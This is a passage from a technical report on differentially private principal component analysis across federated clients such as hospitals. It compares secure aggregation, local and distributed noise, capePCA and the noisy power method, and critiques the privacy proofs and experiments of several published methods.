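| 10 | 1.18 | 105 |
| 8 | 1.32 | 118 |
| 1 | 3.73 | 335 |

With 20 clients, Bonawitz and colleagues' threshold guarantees eight, so using their protocol with a safe margin raises the noise by a little under 60%. The last row shows local noise, where a hospital that trusts nobody else must add the full amount itself.

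Dropouts are easier to handle than collusion between hospitals, which nobody can detect. The remaining hospitals can see when others have dropped out, and they can refuse to unmask the total if too few are left.

The masks also hide whether a hospital added its noise. A programming error might leave it out, or a researcher might skip it to get less noisy components. If one of 20 hospitals omits its noise, ε rises only from 1 to about 1.03. But if all the hospitals run the same faulty software, the total has no noise and no privacy guarantee, so an independent test of the noise generator is more useful than a larger margin of noise.

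If all clients generate a single noise matrix from a shared secret seed, one curious client can break the privacy guarantee completely, as Kairouz and colleagues point out. The noise has exactly the right distribution, but anyone with the seed and the noisy total can subtract it.

### Noise that cancels

Before discrete noise was available for secure aggregation, Imtiaz and Sarwate (2018), in *Distributed Differentially-Private Algorithms for Matrix and Tensor Factorization*, proposed another way to match a trusted server. Their method, capePCA, needs a helper that generates random noise and that the hospitals trust. Hospital j sends

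Aⱼ + Eⱼ + Fⱼ + Gⱼ,

where Aⱼ is its local matrix and the other three terms are noise:

- Eⱼ comes from the helper, which chooses these matrices so that they add up to zero over all hospitals. Its variance is (1 − 1/N)σ².
- Fⱼ comes from the server and has the same variance.
- Gⱼ comes from the hospital itself and has variance σ²/N.

The server knows Fⱼ and can subtract it, but Eⱼ + Gⱼ, whose variances add up to σ², still masks the message. The helper knows Eⱼ, but Fⱼ + Gⱼ gives the same protection against the helper. When the server adds up all the messages and subtracts the Fⱼ, the Eⱼ cancel and only the Gⱼ remain. Their total variance is σ², the same as if a trusted server had added the noise. The Fⱼ are unnecessary if there are at least three hospitals and at least two of them do not collude.

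Imtiaz and Sarwate derive the guarantee from the noise in each message separately. However, the server sees all the messages, and the Eⱼ in them depend on one another. The server learns something about a patient from the sum of the messages and more from the differences between them. Together, these increase μ, the ratio of sensitivity to noise, by a factor of √(2N/(N + 1)). For 20 hospitals the factor is 1.38, so the true ε towards the server is about 1.4 instead of 1. Raising all the noise by 38% would restore the guarantee. Secure aggregation avoids the problem because the server never sees the separate messages.

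Imtiaz and Sarwate also calculate that, with N sites of equal size, the noise in their scheme has N times less variance than plain local noise. Their formula gives a much larger gain when the sites are very unequal. If 19 sites have one record each and the twentieth has 9,981, the factor is 4.75 million. It is this large because, in the method they compare against, the server takes an unweighted average of the sites' averages, and a site with one record needs very large noise to protect its average. If the sites send sums, as in this report's examples, local noise has N times the variance whatever the sites' sizes.

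The scheme also needs more communication than masking, and masking needs no helper. The helper and the server each send every hospital a full d×d matrix, so 60 matrices cross the network in the 20-hospital example instead of 20. CapePCA is therefore attractive mainly where a trusted helper already exists and the partners want to avoid a cryptographic protocol.

### Reasons to accept local noise

Local noise needs neither cryptography nor a helper, and its guarantee does not depend on anyone else's behaviour. It holds even if all other hospitals collude, the server invents clients, or everyone else forgets to add noise. A clinic can send its matrix whenever it is ready.

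A hospital can also give the same noisy matrix to another consortium later without further privacy loss. With distributed noise, it would have to add a new share of noise for each consortium, and each total would use more of the privacy budget.

The server can inspect each message, which it can't do under secure aggregation. If one hospital has forgotten to scale its measurements, its matrix will look different from the others even with noise, and the server can leave it out.

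A small number of large hospitals can get these advantages with little loss of accuracy. With three hospitals, local noise would have a spectral norm of about 130 instead of 75. With hundreds of clients, or with clients that hold only a few records each, the loss of accuracy usually outweighs the advantages.

### Components from a stream of records

The method of Grammenos and colleagues also uses local noise, in its case because it has to run on devices with little memory. Each client receives its records one at a time and collects them in a batch. When the batch is full, the client computes its covariance matrix a few columns at a time, adds Gaussian noise to those columns, and uses them to update a running estimate of the top components, so it never has to store a d×d matrix. The client then merges the result with its estimate from earlier batches. It can also change the number of components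 it keeps, depending on how large the last one is relative to the others.

Nodes higher up the tree then merge the clients' estimates in pairs. The order of the data does not affect the result, and no node has to wait for a slow client.

Secure aggregation does not fit because the matrices are merged rather than added, so each client must add full noise. Each batch also needs its own noise. If 20 hospitals each split 500 records into batches of 25, there are 400 noisy matrices. Simply adding them would give noise with a spectral norm of about 1,500, which exceeds the eigengap.

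This calculation uses the noise from Analyze Gauss. The privacy lemma of Grammenos and colleagues asks for far more. For a batch of n records, the standard deviation in each entry of the averaged covariance matrix is

ω = (4d/(εn)) · √(2 ln(d²/(δ√(2π)))) + √2/(n√ε).

With d = 100 measurements, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the lemma's ω is about 2,500/n. Analyze Gauss needs 5.3/n for the same guarantee, where neighboring datasets differ by one replaced record. The lemma's noise is nearly 480 times larger because its proof multiplies the largest noise value in the matrix by the largest possible sum of changes over all entries, 2d. The exact analysis uses only the square root of the sum of squared changes, which is at most √2. For a hospital that puts all 500 records in one batch, the lemma's ω is about 5, compared with an eigengap of 0.1 in the averaged matrix.

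The lemma assumes that no record is longer than 1. Its proof in the appendix also assumes that the records are all perpendicular to one another, which is impossible when there are more records than measurements per record. This seems to be a slip, since the proof uses only the records' lengths. A more practical concern is that the printed algorithm has no clipping step, so whoever runs it must enforce the length limit separately.

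The lemma also gives a minimum batch size for a chosen noise level, but the printed formula has one factor inverted. For noise of 0.01 per entry with 100 measurements, it gives a minimum of less than one record. Deriving the minimum from the equation for ω instead gives about 252,000 records.

Grammenos and colleagues tested the private version on images of digits and measurements of wines, with batches of 25 and ε = δ = 0.1. They plotted the data along the first two components and found that the noisy components preserved its structure, often better than an earlier private method did. These plots are weak evidence that the method is accurate under a meaningful privacy guarantee. A δ of 0.1 would permit a method that publishes a patient's whole record one time in ten. And for 784-pixel images, the lemma requires noise of about 6,800 in each entry, although no entry can exceed 1 if the images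 have length at most 1. Since the structure survived, either the images were much longer than the lemma allows or the noise was much smaller than it requires.

### Four clients and sixteen

Koskela and colleagues compared the method of Grammenos and colleagues with their own, which uses distributed noise, by measuring the relative error of the estimated covariance matrix. The error of the Grammenos method grew as the number of clients rose from 4 to 16. The accuracy of the distributed-noise method does not depend on the number of clients, because each of the N clients adds noise with variance σ²/N.

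The direction of the result is what we would expect from adding up the clients' noise, since going from 4 to 16 clients doubles the standard deviation of the total local noise. The size of the difference between the two methods is harder to attribute to noise alone, because the method of Grammenos and colleagues also discards part of each client's matrix before merging. The oversized noise from that method's own lemma appears not to have contributed, since Koskela and colleagues describe its clients as using Analyze Gauss.

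An earlier experiment isolates the accuracy lost by discarding directions. In *Differentially-private Distributed Principal Component Analysis* (2018), Imtiaz and Sarwate had ten sites add full local noise and then send only their leading eigenvectors, scaled by the square roots of the eigenvalues. The combined components were clearly better than those a site could compute alone, but on all three datasets they captured noticeably less variation than components computed from the sites' full noisy matrices.

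### Clients of unequal size

With local noise, including small clients in a plain sum can make the components less accurate, because a clinic with three patients adds as much noise as a hospital with 500. Suppose one hospital has 9,810 patients and 19 clinics have ten each. The hospital's matrix alone would have an eigengap of 981 and noise of 75. Adding the clinics' matrices raises the eigengap to 1,000 and the noise to 335, so the consortium would get better components by leaving the clinics out.

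The server can avoid this by weighting the messages. Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Federated PCA and Estimation for Spiked Covariance Matrices*, worked out the best accuracy any method can achieve when each client must protect its own messages. They assume the spiked covariance model, with normally distributed records and k strong directions. If client j has nⱼ records and a privacy parameter εⱼ, the smallest possible squared error is, up to logarithmic factors, proportional to

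1/(w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N), where wⱼ is the smaller of nⱼ/(dk) and (nⱼεⱼ/(dk))².

The weight wⱼ measures how much client j contributes. The first expression reflects sampling error and the second the noise for privacy. With 100 measurements, one component and ε = 1, they are equal at 100 records. Above that size a client's weight grows in proportion to its records, and below it the weight falls with their square:

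| How 10,000 patients are divided | Weight of each client | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hospital with 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 hospitals with 500 | 5 | 100 |
| 500 clinics with 20 | 0.04 | 20 |
| 10,000 phones with 1 | 0.0001 | 1 |

By this formula, dividing the patients among 20 hospitals loses no information, while dividing them among 500 clinics loses four-fifths of it. Dividing them among 10,000 phones loses almost all of it, which agrees with the noise of 7,500 calculated earlier.

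Li and colleagues describe the rule as a harmonic mean. If client j alone could achieve a squared error of eⱼ, all the clients together can achieve about 1/(1/e₁ + 1/e₂ + …), which is the harmonic mean of their errors divided by the number of clients. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, this combined error is never larger than the best client's own, so a tiny clinic doesn't reduce accuracy if its weight is small enough. Clients whose individual results are useless can also produce an accurate result together if there are enough of them.

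To come close to this limit, Li and colleagues have each client compute its leading components, add noise and send them to the server. The server forms a weighted average, extracts the components again, and then requests noisy eigenvalues from the clients. In practice, adding noise locally may still reduce accuracy for the 20 hospitals, because the formula leaves out constants. The method also relies on the assumed model to add less noise than Analyze Gauss does, and it inherits the weaker guarantee of Cai and colleagues' method. Finally, it assumes that all hospitals' patients follow the same distribution, which may not be true across regions or specialties.

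The lower limit applies only when the server sees each client's message. With secure aggregation, the 10,000 phones could in principle match the accuracy of a single hospital with 10,000 patients.

### When each person needs a separate answer

Some genetic studies cannot use secure aggregation for their main result because they need an answer about each participant. Before looking for variants linked to a disease, researchers group participants by ancestry, since differences in ancestry can produce false links. The server must assign each person to a group, which it cannot do from the sum over participants that secure aggregation provides.

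In *Privacy preserving identification of population stratification for collaborative genomic research* by Dervishi, Li and colleagues (2023), a server computes the components from public genomes rather than private ones and sends them to the researchers. Each researcher calculates the participants' positions along these components, adds Laplace noise and returns the noisy positions. The server combines the positions from all researchers and assigns each person to a population.

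When the researchers' data included several populations, about nine in ten of the method's assignments to a population were correct (precision 0.89), and it found about nine in ten of a population's members (recall 0.88). A membership attack detected 19% of participants (a power of 0.19). With only one population, it detected 39%, still less than an attack on the summary statistics that genetic studies routinely share.

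Dervishi and colleagues set the sensitivity to the range of positions in the public data. A participant from a population missing from the public data may fall outside that range. The noise would then be too small for the stated ε unless the researcher first moves the participant's position to the edge of the range.

A 2026 study from the same group, *Privacy-Preserving Clustering Algorithm and Parameter Selection for Collaborative Population Stratification*, replaces the public components with a distributed PCA. Each party sends its leading local components, and the server merges them into a shared set. The study compares adding local Laplace noise to the positions after the PCA, to the genotypes before it, and to the genotypes with no PCA. The server tries several clustering methods on the noisy data and recommends one, without further privacy loss.

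On two public genome collections, openSNP and 1000 Genomes, the server reliably picked a strong method. Both versions with PCA grouped people more accurately than the version without it, ran faster and needed far less communication. The higher accuracy is expected, because without PCA the distance between two people includes the noise in every genetic variant, while the projection keeps only the noise along a few components. At small ε, membership attacks also had less power against the versions with PCA.

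According to the study's system model, the parties send their local components first and add noise only in a later step, which leaves a gap in the privacy guarantee that the 2023 method did not have. The ε of the later step does not cover those components, which can reveal whose genomes a small party holds. Using public components avoids this risk, and adding noise to the first message would too.

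## Adding noise to smaller messages with the power method

With distributed noise, hospitals can match the accuracy of a trusted server, but each one must still send every distinct entry of its local matrix. There are d(d + 1)/2 of these, or 5,050 for 100 measurements and 200 million for 20,000 genes. Recommender systems have the same problem. *Differentially private and decentralized randomized power method* (Nicolas, Maouche and colleagues, 2024) uses MovieLens, a collection of ratings of 10,677 films by 71,567 users. Each user would have to send all 57 million distinct entries of the matrix.

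The products XᵀXV in subspace iteration have only d×k entries, but they can still reveal the local matrix if clients send them without noise. The private version, called the noisy power method, therefore adds noise to every product.

### Noise in every round

The method runs subspace iteration for T rounds, starting from a random d×k matrix V with orthonormal columns (perpendicular and of length 1). Each of the N clients first clips its records to length at most C. In each round, every client multiplies its matrix by V and adds normal noise with variance σ²/N to each entry of the product. Secure aggregation gives the server the sum of these noisy products, which equals the total matrix times V plus noise with variance σ² in each entry. The server then orthonormalizes the columns of this sum to get the next V.

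Removing a patient's record x changes the exact sum by xxᵀV. This is the column x times the row (Vᵀx)ᵀ, so its Frobenius norm is |x|·|Vᵀx|. The columns of V are perpendicular and have length 1, so |Vᵀx| is at most |x|. The norm is therefore at most |x|², and the sensitivity is at most C². This bound is the same as for the full matrix and does not grow with k.

The rule for adding up releases gives μ = √T·C²/σ for T rounds. Each round therefore needs √T times as much noise to keep the total ε the same as for a single release. The consortium must choose T before it starts, because the noise in the first round depends on T.

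### How many rounds to run

More rounds bring V closer to the true components but put more noise in each product. The table shows this for the 20 hospitals and one component, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for all rounds together:

| Rounds | Noise per entry | Typical angle of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 33° |
| 2 | 5.3 | 14° |
| 4 | 7.5 | 4.2° |
| 6 | 9.1 | 2.8° |
| 10 | 11.8 | 3.4° |
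| 20 | 16.7 | 4.8° |
| 100 | 37.3 | 11° |

In the first few rounds, most of the error comes from the random start, and each round roughly halves that error. After that, most of the error comes from the noise added in the last round, because later multiplications shrink the noise from earlier rounds. Running the 1,000 rounds that Hartebrodt and Röttger used on digit images would leave an angle of 36 degrees.

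Even with six rounds, the best choice, the power method's angle is more than twice the 1.1 degrees of Analyze Gauss. Its advantage here is that each hospital sends 600 numbers instead of 5,050. If public data provide a first guess within 10 degrees of the true component, three rounds reduce the angle to about 2 degrees.

### Why a random start can fail

In 2014, Moritz Hardt and Eric Price proved that the power method still converges if the noise in every round is small enough. Koskela and colleagues restate the result, which sets two conditions. To bring the sine of the angle down to ζ, the spectral norm of the noise must be at most ζ/5 times the eigengap. The noise along the true components has a separate and often stricter limit. For one component it is

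eigengap/(5τ√d),

where a larger τ makes success more likely. The √d appears because a random guess in d dimensions typically has only about 1/√d of its length along the true component. Noise can easily drown out such a weak signal.

This can make the method fail with the large matrices for which it would save the most communication. Suppose the 20 hospitals had 10,000 measurements per patient and the same two leading eigenvalues. Analyze Gauss would be off by about 11 degrees. The power method's first guess would have about 1% of its length in the right direction. With eight rounds, the noise in each product would have a length of about 1,050, while the largest eigenvalue would be 2,000, so each early round would less than double that 1%. The angle would be about 40 degrees after eight or nine rounds, and more rounds would not help because of the extra noise.

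The remedies are a public starting guess or more patients.

### Less noise for many columns

Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues improved the analysis in 2016 for the case where V has more columns than the analyst needs. If the analyst wants k components and V has at least 2q columns, for some q ≥ k, the relevant gap is λ_k − λ_(q+1) instead of λ_k − λ_(k+1). In the 20-hospital example, with k = 1 and q = 2, this gap is about 1,930 instead of 1,000.

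But the privacy analysis of the time called for more noise as columns were added, because it set the noise in proportion to √k times the largest entry of V, where k is the number of columns. Nicolas and colleagues replaced that quantity with the length of V's longest row. A row with k entries is never longer than √k times its largest entry, so the new rule never adds more noise than the old one. Everyone can already see V, so adapting the noise to it reveals nothing new.

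Nicolas and colleagues also changed what the guarantee covers. The earlier work protected a change to one entry of the total matrix. This matrix is symmetric, so an entry can change alone only if it is on the diagonal, but a new film rating changes many entries. They allow any symmetric change C for which the sum of the squared row totals of |C| is at most 1. They corrected mistakes in a privacy proof that several papers had copied, and their own proof also covers ε above 1.

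For whole patients, the sensitivity C² derived above is the better choice because it never requires more noise than applying the row rule to every record of length up to C.

Nicolas and colleagues also use secure aggregation. Without it, if each of the 71,567 MovieLens users were a client, the local noise in the sum would be 268 times as large.

They tested the method with 32 columns and three rounds. They used the noisy components to filter the table of users and items, as some recommender systems do, and compared the result with exact filtering:

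| Dataset | Users | Items | ε for a relative error of about 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EachMovie | 74,425 | 1,649 | 5 to 10 |
| MovieLens | 71,567 | 10,677 | about 20 |

Earlier decentralised methods needed an ε of at least 1,000 to reach similar errors. Even the older method run by a trusted server needed an ε about four times as large as the new method's.

The improvement is real, but the privacy guarantee is weak. It covers a single interaction between a user and an item, and the average MovieLens user has 111 interactions. An ε of 20 is already high for one interaction, so the result gives almost no evidence of how well the method protects a person. The method also assumes that no user drops out.

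For the 20 hospitals, the lower noise makes extra columns useful. Suppose they run two rounds with four columns, then privately measure the variation within those four directions to separate the first component from the others. The typical angle is about 2 degrees, compared with 2.8 for one column and six rounds. Each hospital sends 810 numbers.

### Three stages instead of one matrix

Koskela and colleagues combined the power method with private ways to choose k and estimate the eigenvalues. Every stage is a sum over clients, so the method works with secure aggregation.

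**Choosing k.** The server publishes a random seed, from which every client generates the same d×r matrix G with independent normal entries of variance 1/r. Each client multiplies its records by Gᵀ, which shortens them to r numbers, and clips them again. It then computes an r×r local matrix from the short records and adds its noise share. The server counts the eigenvalues of the noisy sum that exceed

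σ·(2√r + 2√ln(2/ρ)).

With probability at least 1 − ρ, the noise stays below this threshold. The count then never exceeds the true rank of the data, and it includes every eigenvalue of the exact r×r matrix that is more than twice the threshold.

On the MNIST digits, with 784 pixels and ε = 2, the noisy eigenvalues closely matched the dominant part of the true spectrum for r = 20, 50 and 80. The guarantee that the number of components won't exceed the rank is weak, because the rank of real data is often d. In the 20-hospital example, the projection concentrates 7,000 units of weak variation from 98 directions into 20. With r = 20 and ε = 1 for this stage alone, the threshold is about 48 for ρ = 0.05, and nearly all 20 eigenvalues would exceed it. The rule would then select about 20 components, although only two stand out. An analyst can instead look for a sharp drop in the noisy eigenvalues,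 with no further privacy loss.

**Finding the directions.** The clients run the noisy power method for T rounds with k columns.

To measure the variation, the server sends out the final V, and each client returns the k×k matrix VᵀXᵀXV with a share of symmetric noise added. The server sums these to get Y. The sensitivity is at most C² because |Vᵀx| is at most |x|. The server's estimate of the total matrix is VYVᵀ, which it never has to write out in full.

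If σ₁ is the noise in each round of the power method and σ₂ the noise in Y, the last two stages together have

μ = C²·√(T/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

### What the error bound means

Koskela and colleagues prove that, with high probability and enough rounds, the spectral norm of the error is at most

√2·(λ_(k+1) + λ₁ζ) + σ₂·(2√k + 2√ln(2/ρ)).

The part with √2 is the error from the directions. It includes λ_(k+1), the largest eigenvalue left out, because no matrix built from k components can have a smaller error. The number ζ is an upper bound on the sine of the largest angle between the noisy and true subspaces. It is of order kσ₁√d/(λ_k − λ_(k+1)), up to a logarithmic factor, and never exceeds 1.

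The rest is the noise in Y, which grows with √k instead of √d. With ten components and 561 measurements, 2√k is 6.3. The corresponding factor for Analyze Gauss, 2√d, is 47.

The bound suggests giving more of the privacy budget to the power method when the eigengap is small, until the two parts are about equal. However, the bound is too loose to predict accuracy in a study of moderate size. For the 20 hospitals with one component and six rounds, the constants in the appendix give a limit of at least 5.4 for ζ, which is a sine and cannot exceed 1. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the direction, although the typical angle is about 3 degrees.

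### Fewer numbers and a smaller error

The main PCA experiment used 10,299 records, each containing 561 features computed from smartphone motion sensor data for 2.56 seconds of someone's movement. The privacy guarantee therefore protects each record individually, not all of a person's records together. Koskela and colleagues set k to 10, 20 or 40 and ran three rounds. They compared the estimated matrix with the best possible matrix of rank k, measuring the error in the Frobenius norm.

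The new method had a lower error than Analyze Gauss for every k and ε tested, with the largest gains at small ε. The same pattern held on a dataset of house-number images with 3,072 values each. On a second set of motion data, at ε = 0.16, it preserved the blocks of correlated features, while the estimate from Analyze Gauss was mostly noise.

It seems odd that the method with more releases, and so more noise in each, should be more accurate. A thought experiment helps explain why. Suppose the true matrix were zero. Analyze Gauss would keep the k largest eigenvalues of a 561×561 noise matrix, and the largest are the ones that noise has inflated most. The three-stage method would pick k meaningless directions too, but it would then measure the variation along them with fresh noise that had no part in choosing them. This table gives the Frobenius norm of what each method would report at ε =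 1, if the power method and the final measurement use equal noise:

| k | Numbers sent per client, new method | False variation, new method | False variation, Analyze Gauss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16,885 | 75 | 530 |
| 20 | 33,870 | 150 | 720 |
| 40 | 68,140 | 300 | 960 |

Analyze Gauss sends 157,641 numbers in every case. Its disadvantage is largest when many of the k components are too weak to stand out from the noise. This also explains why the gains were largest at small ε.

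The improvement therefore comes from measuring the variation again, which a consortium can also do after Analyze Gauss. The clients would send the full noisy matrix once and the k×k matrix once. With two releases instead of four, each would need about 30% less noise, and the method would not have to recover from a random start. Koskela and colleagues did not test this combination, but for 561 features, where the full matrix takes about 0.6 megabytes at 32 bits per number, it would probably beat both methods they compared.

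They mainly wanted to train classifiers faster by using the estimated matrix to adjust the direction and size of each training step. On image data at ε = 2, their estimate worked about as well as a full noisy matrix and needed much less communication. At the smallest values of ε, simpler training methods that do not use the matrix were as good or better, because the estimated directions were too noisy to help.

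### When the eigengap is small

A small eigengap hurts the power method more than Analyze Gauss if the analyst needs the directions themselves. Suppose the 20 hospitals' second eigenvalue were 1,800 instead of 1,000. Each round would remove only a tenth of the error towards the second component. With one column, about 30 rounds would work best, and the extra noise would leave the estimate more than 6 degrees off, compared with 1.5 degrees for Analyze Gauss.

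Extra columns solve this problem if the eigenvalues drop soon afterwards. With four columns, the iteration can find the first two components together in two rounds, and the final measurement can separate them to within about 3 degrees. If the eigenvalues decline slowly, a few extra columns hardly speed up convergence.

As with Analyze Gauss, a small gap matters much less if the analyst only wants to approximate the total matrix.

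### Several local steps between messages

Secure aggregation requires set-up in every round, so a method with fewer rounds may be useful even if its messages are no smaller. *FedPower* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) lets each client multiply V by its own local matrix several times before sending the result. The clients' columns can rotate relative to one another during these local steps, so the server rotates each result to match a chosen client's before averaging them. The server can also continue with the clients that answer first, but this adds some sampling error.

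Local steps pull each hospital's estimate towards the components of its own patients, and more rounds don't remove this error. The theorem on this drift limits the relative difference between each client's averaged matrix and the overall one, to about 6% with the 20 hospitals' eigenvalues. Hospitals of 500 patients would probably differ by more than that through chance alone. Guo and colleagues suggest starting with many local steps and gradually reducing them until the clients communicate after every step.

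FedPower reduces the number of messages but not the noise, because clients add noise after every local step, including those whose results they never send, so T counts all the steps. The prescribed noise is also larger than necessary. Even for protecting against the replacement of a record, it is about 3.6 times what the exact Gaussian formula requires with one column, and 11.5 times with ten. Each client must also protect its message from the server by itself, so the method gains nothing from secure aggregation. In Nicolas and colleagues' tests on film ratings, FedPower had the largest errors of all the methods, which they attribute to its worst-case noise.

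### No server at all

Campbell, Scaglione and Peisert (2025), in *Decentralized Differentially Private Power Method*, address a different division of the data, in which participants hold different measurements of the same samples, as a hospital and an insurer might hold different facts about the same people. No participant can compute a local matrix that includes the products of its own measurements and another participant's.

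Each participant i has a data matrix Xᵢ with one row per measurement, and keeps only its own piece qᵢ of the component. In every round it computes Xᵢᵀqᵢ, a list with one number per sample, and adds noise. The participants repeatedly average these lists with their neighbours until each knows the approximate sum, then each multiplies the sum by its own Xᵢ to update its piece. At the end they share noisy versions of the pieces. The random starting values, which each participant keeps secret, provide some of the privacy.

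Campbell and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 400 measurements of three samples, divided among four participants in a ring. For ε between 10 and 50, the error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was on average 0.16 lower than when each participant published noisy data. This is a proof of concept rather than evidence of practical privacy. In the tests with ε up to 5, δ was as high as 0.26, larger than the 0.1 that Grammenos and colleagues used. The guarantee also covers a change to one row, which here is one measurement across all samples, not one person.

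### PCA as an optimisation problem

The Grassmann manifold is the set of all k-dimensional subspaces of d-dimensional space. Each point is a possible answer to a PCA, so a client can search for the best one by taking small steps that increase the variation captured. Pautrel, Bouchard and colleagues (2026) developed a private method for such curved sets in *Projection-Based Federated Learning on Compact Submanifolds with Geometry-Independent Differential Privacy*.

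At each step, a client takes a random batch of records and computes the direction in which each record would move the subspace. It clips these directions, averages them and adds Gaussian noise. It keeps only the part of the noise that points along the manifold, takes the step, and moves the result to the nearest point on the manifold. After several steps, the server averages the clients' results and moves the average back to the manifold in the same way. Only some of the clients need to take part in each round.

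Earlier methods rebuilt the noise for the local geometry at every step. Pautrel and colleagues instead draw the noise in ordinary space and project it, and they prove that the result has the same distribution. Under their privacy accounting, the method needs five to six times less noise than PriRFed, the closest earlier method. On synthetic federated PCA, this reduced the shortfall from the best solution by a factor of 10 to 27, which is plausible because noise five to six times smaller has 25 to 36 times less variance.

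However, the comparison with PriRFed does not show that optimisation is better than the power method for ordinary PCA. The server sees every client's message, so the clients cannot share the noise. The method is more useful for problems without a simple formula, such as training a neural network whose weights must stay perpendicular. Pautrel and colleagues used it to train such a network to recognise imagined movements from brain signals.

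### Choosing a method

The power method sends fewer numbers than the full matrix only if T·k, the number of rounds times the number of components, is less than about d/2, half the number of measurements. With 100 measurements, ten components and six rounds, it would send more. Even with 5,000 measurements, the full matrix takes up only about 50 megabytes at 32 bits per number, which most hospitals can send once.

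| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Up to a few thousand measurements, secure aggregation available | Full matrix with distributed noise, then a k×k measurement |
| Only one round possible | Full matrix with noise, with eigenvalues corrected for inflation |
| Full matrix too large, clear drop in the eigenvalues | Noisy power method with spare columns, then a k×k measurement |
| Full matrix too large, no clear drop | Approximate the matrix or capture variation, without interpreting single components |
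| A few large hospitals, no secure aggregation | Full matrix with local noise |
| Different measurements of the same people | No well-tested private method among those compared here |

The choice also depends on trust. If the 20 hospitals had to use local noise, the power method's best angle would be about 10 degrees, compared with 5 for the full matrix. In that case, the full matrix is both simpler and more accurate when there are few measurements.

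For 20,000 genes, sending three rounds of ten columns takes 2.4 megabytes instead of 800, but the study still needs enough patients to overcome the noise. If the first component accounts for a fifth of the variation and the second for a tenth, five rounds from a random start would need about 60,000 patients to reach an angle of 6 degrees at ε = 1. A smaller consortium would do better to reduce the number of genes first, using public data or earlier research so that the selection uses none of the privacy budget.
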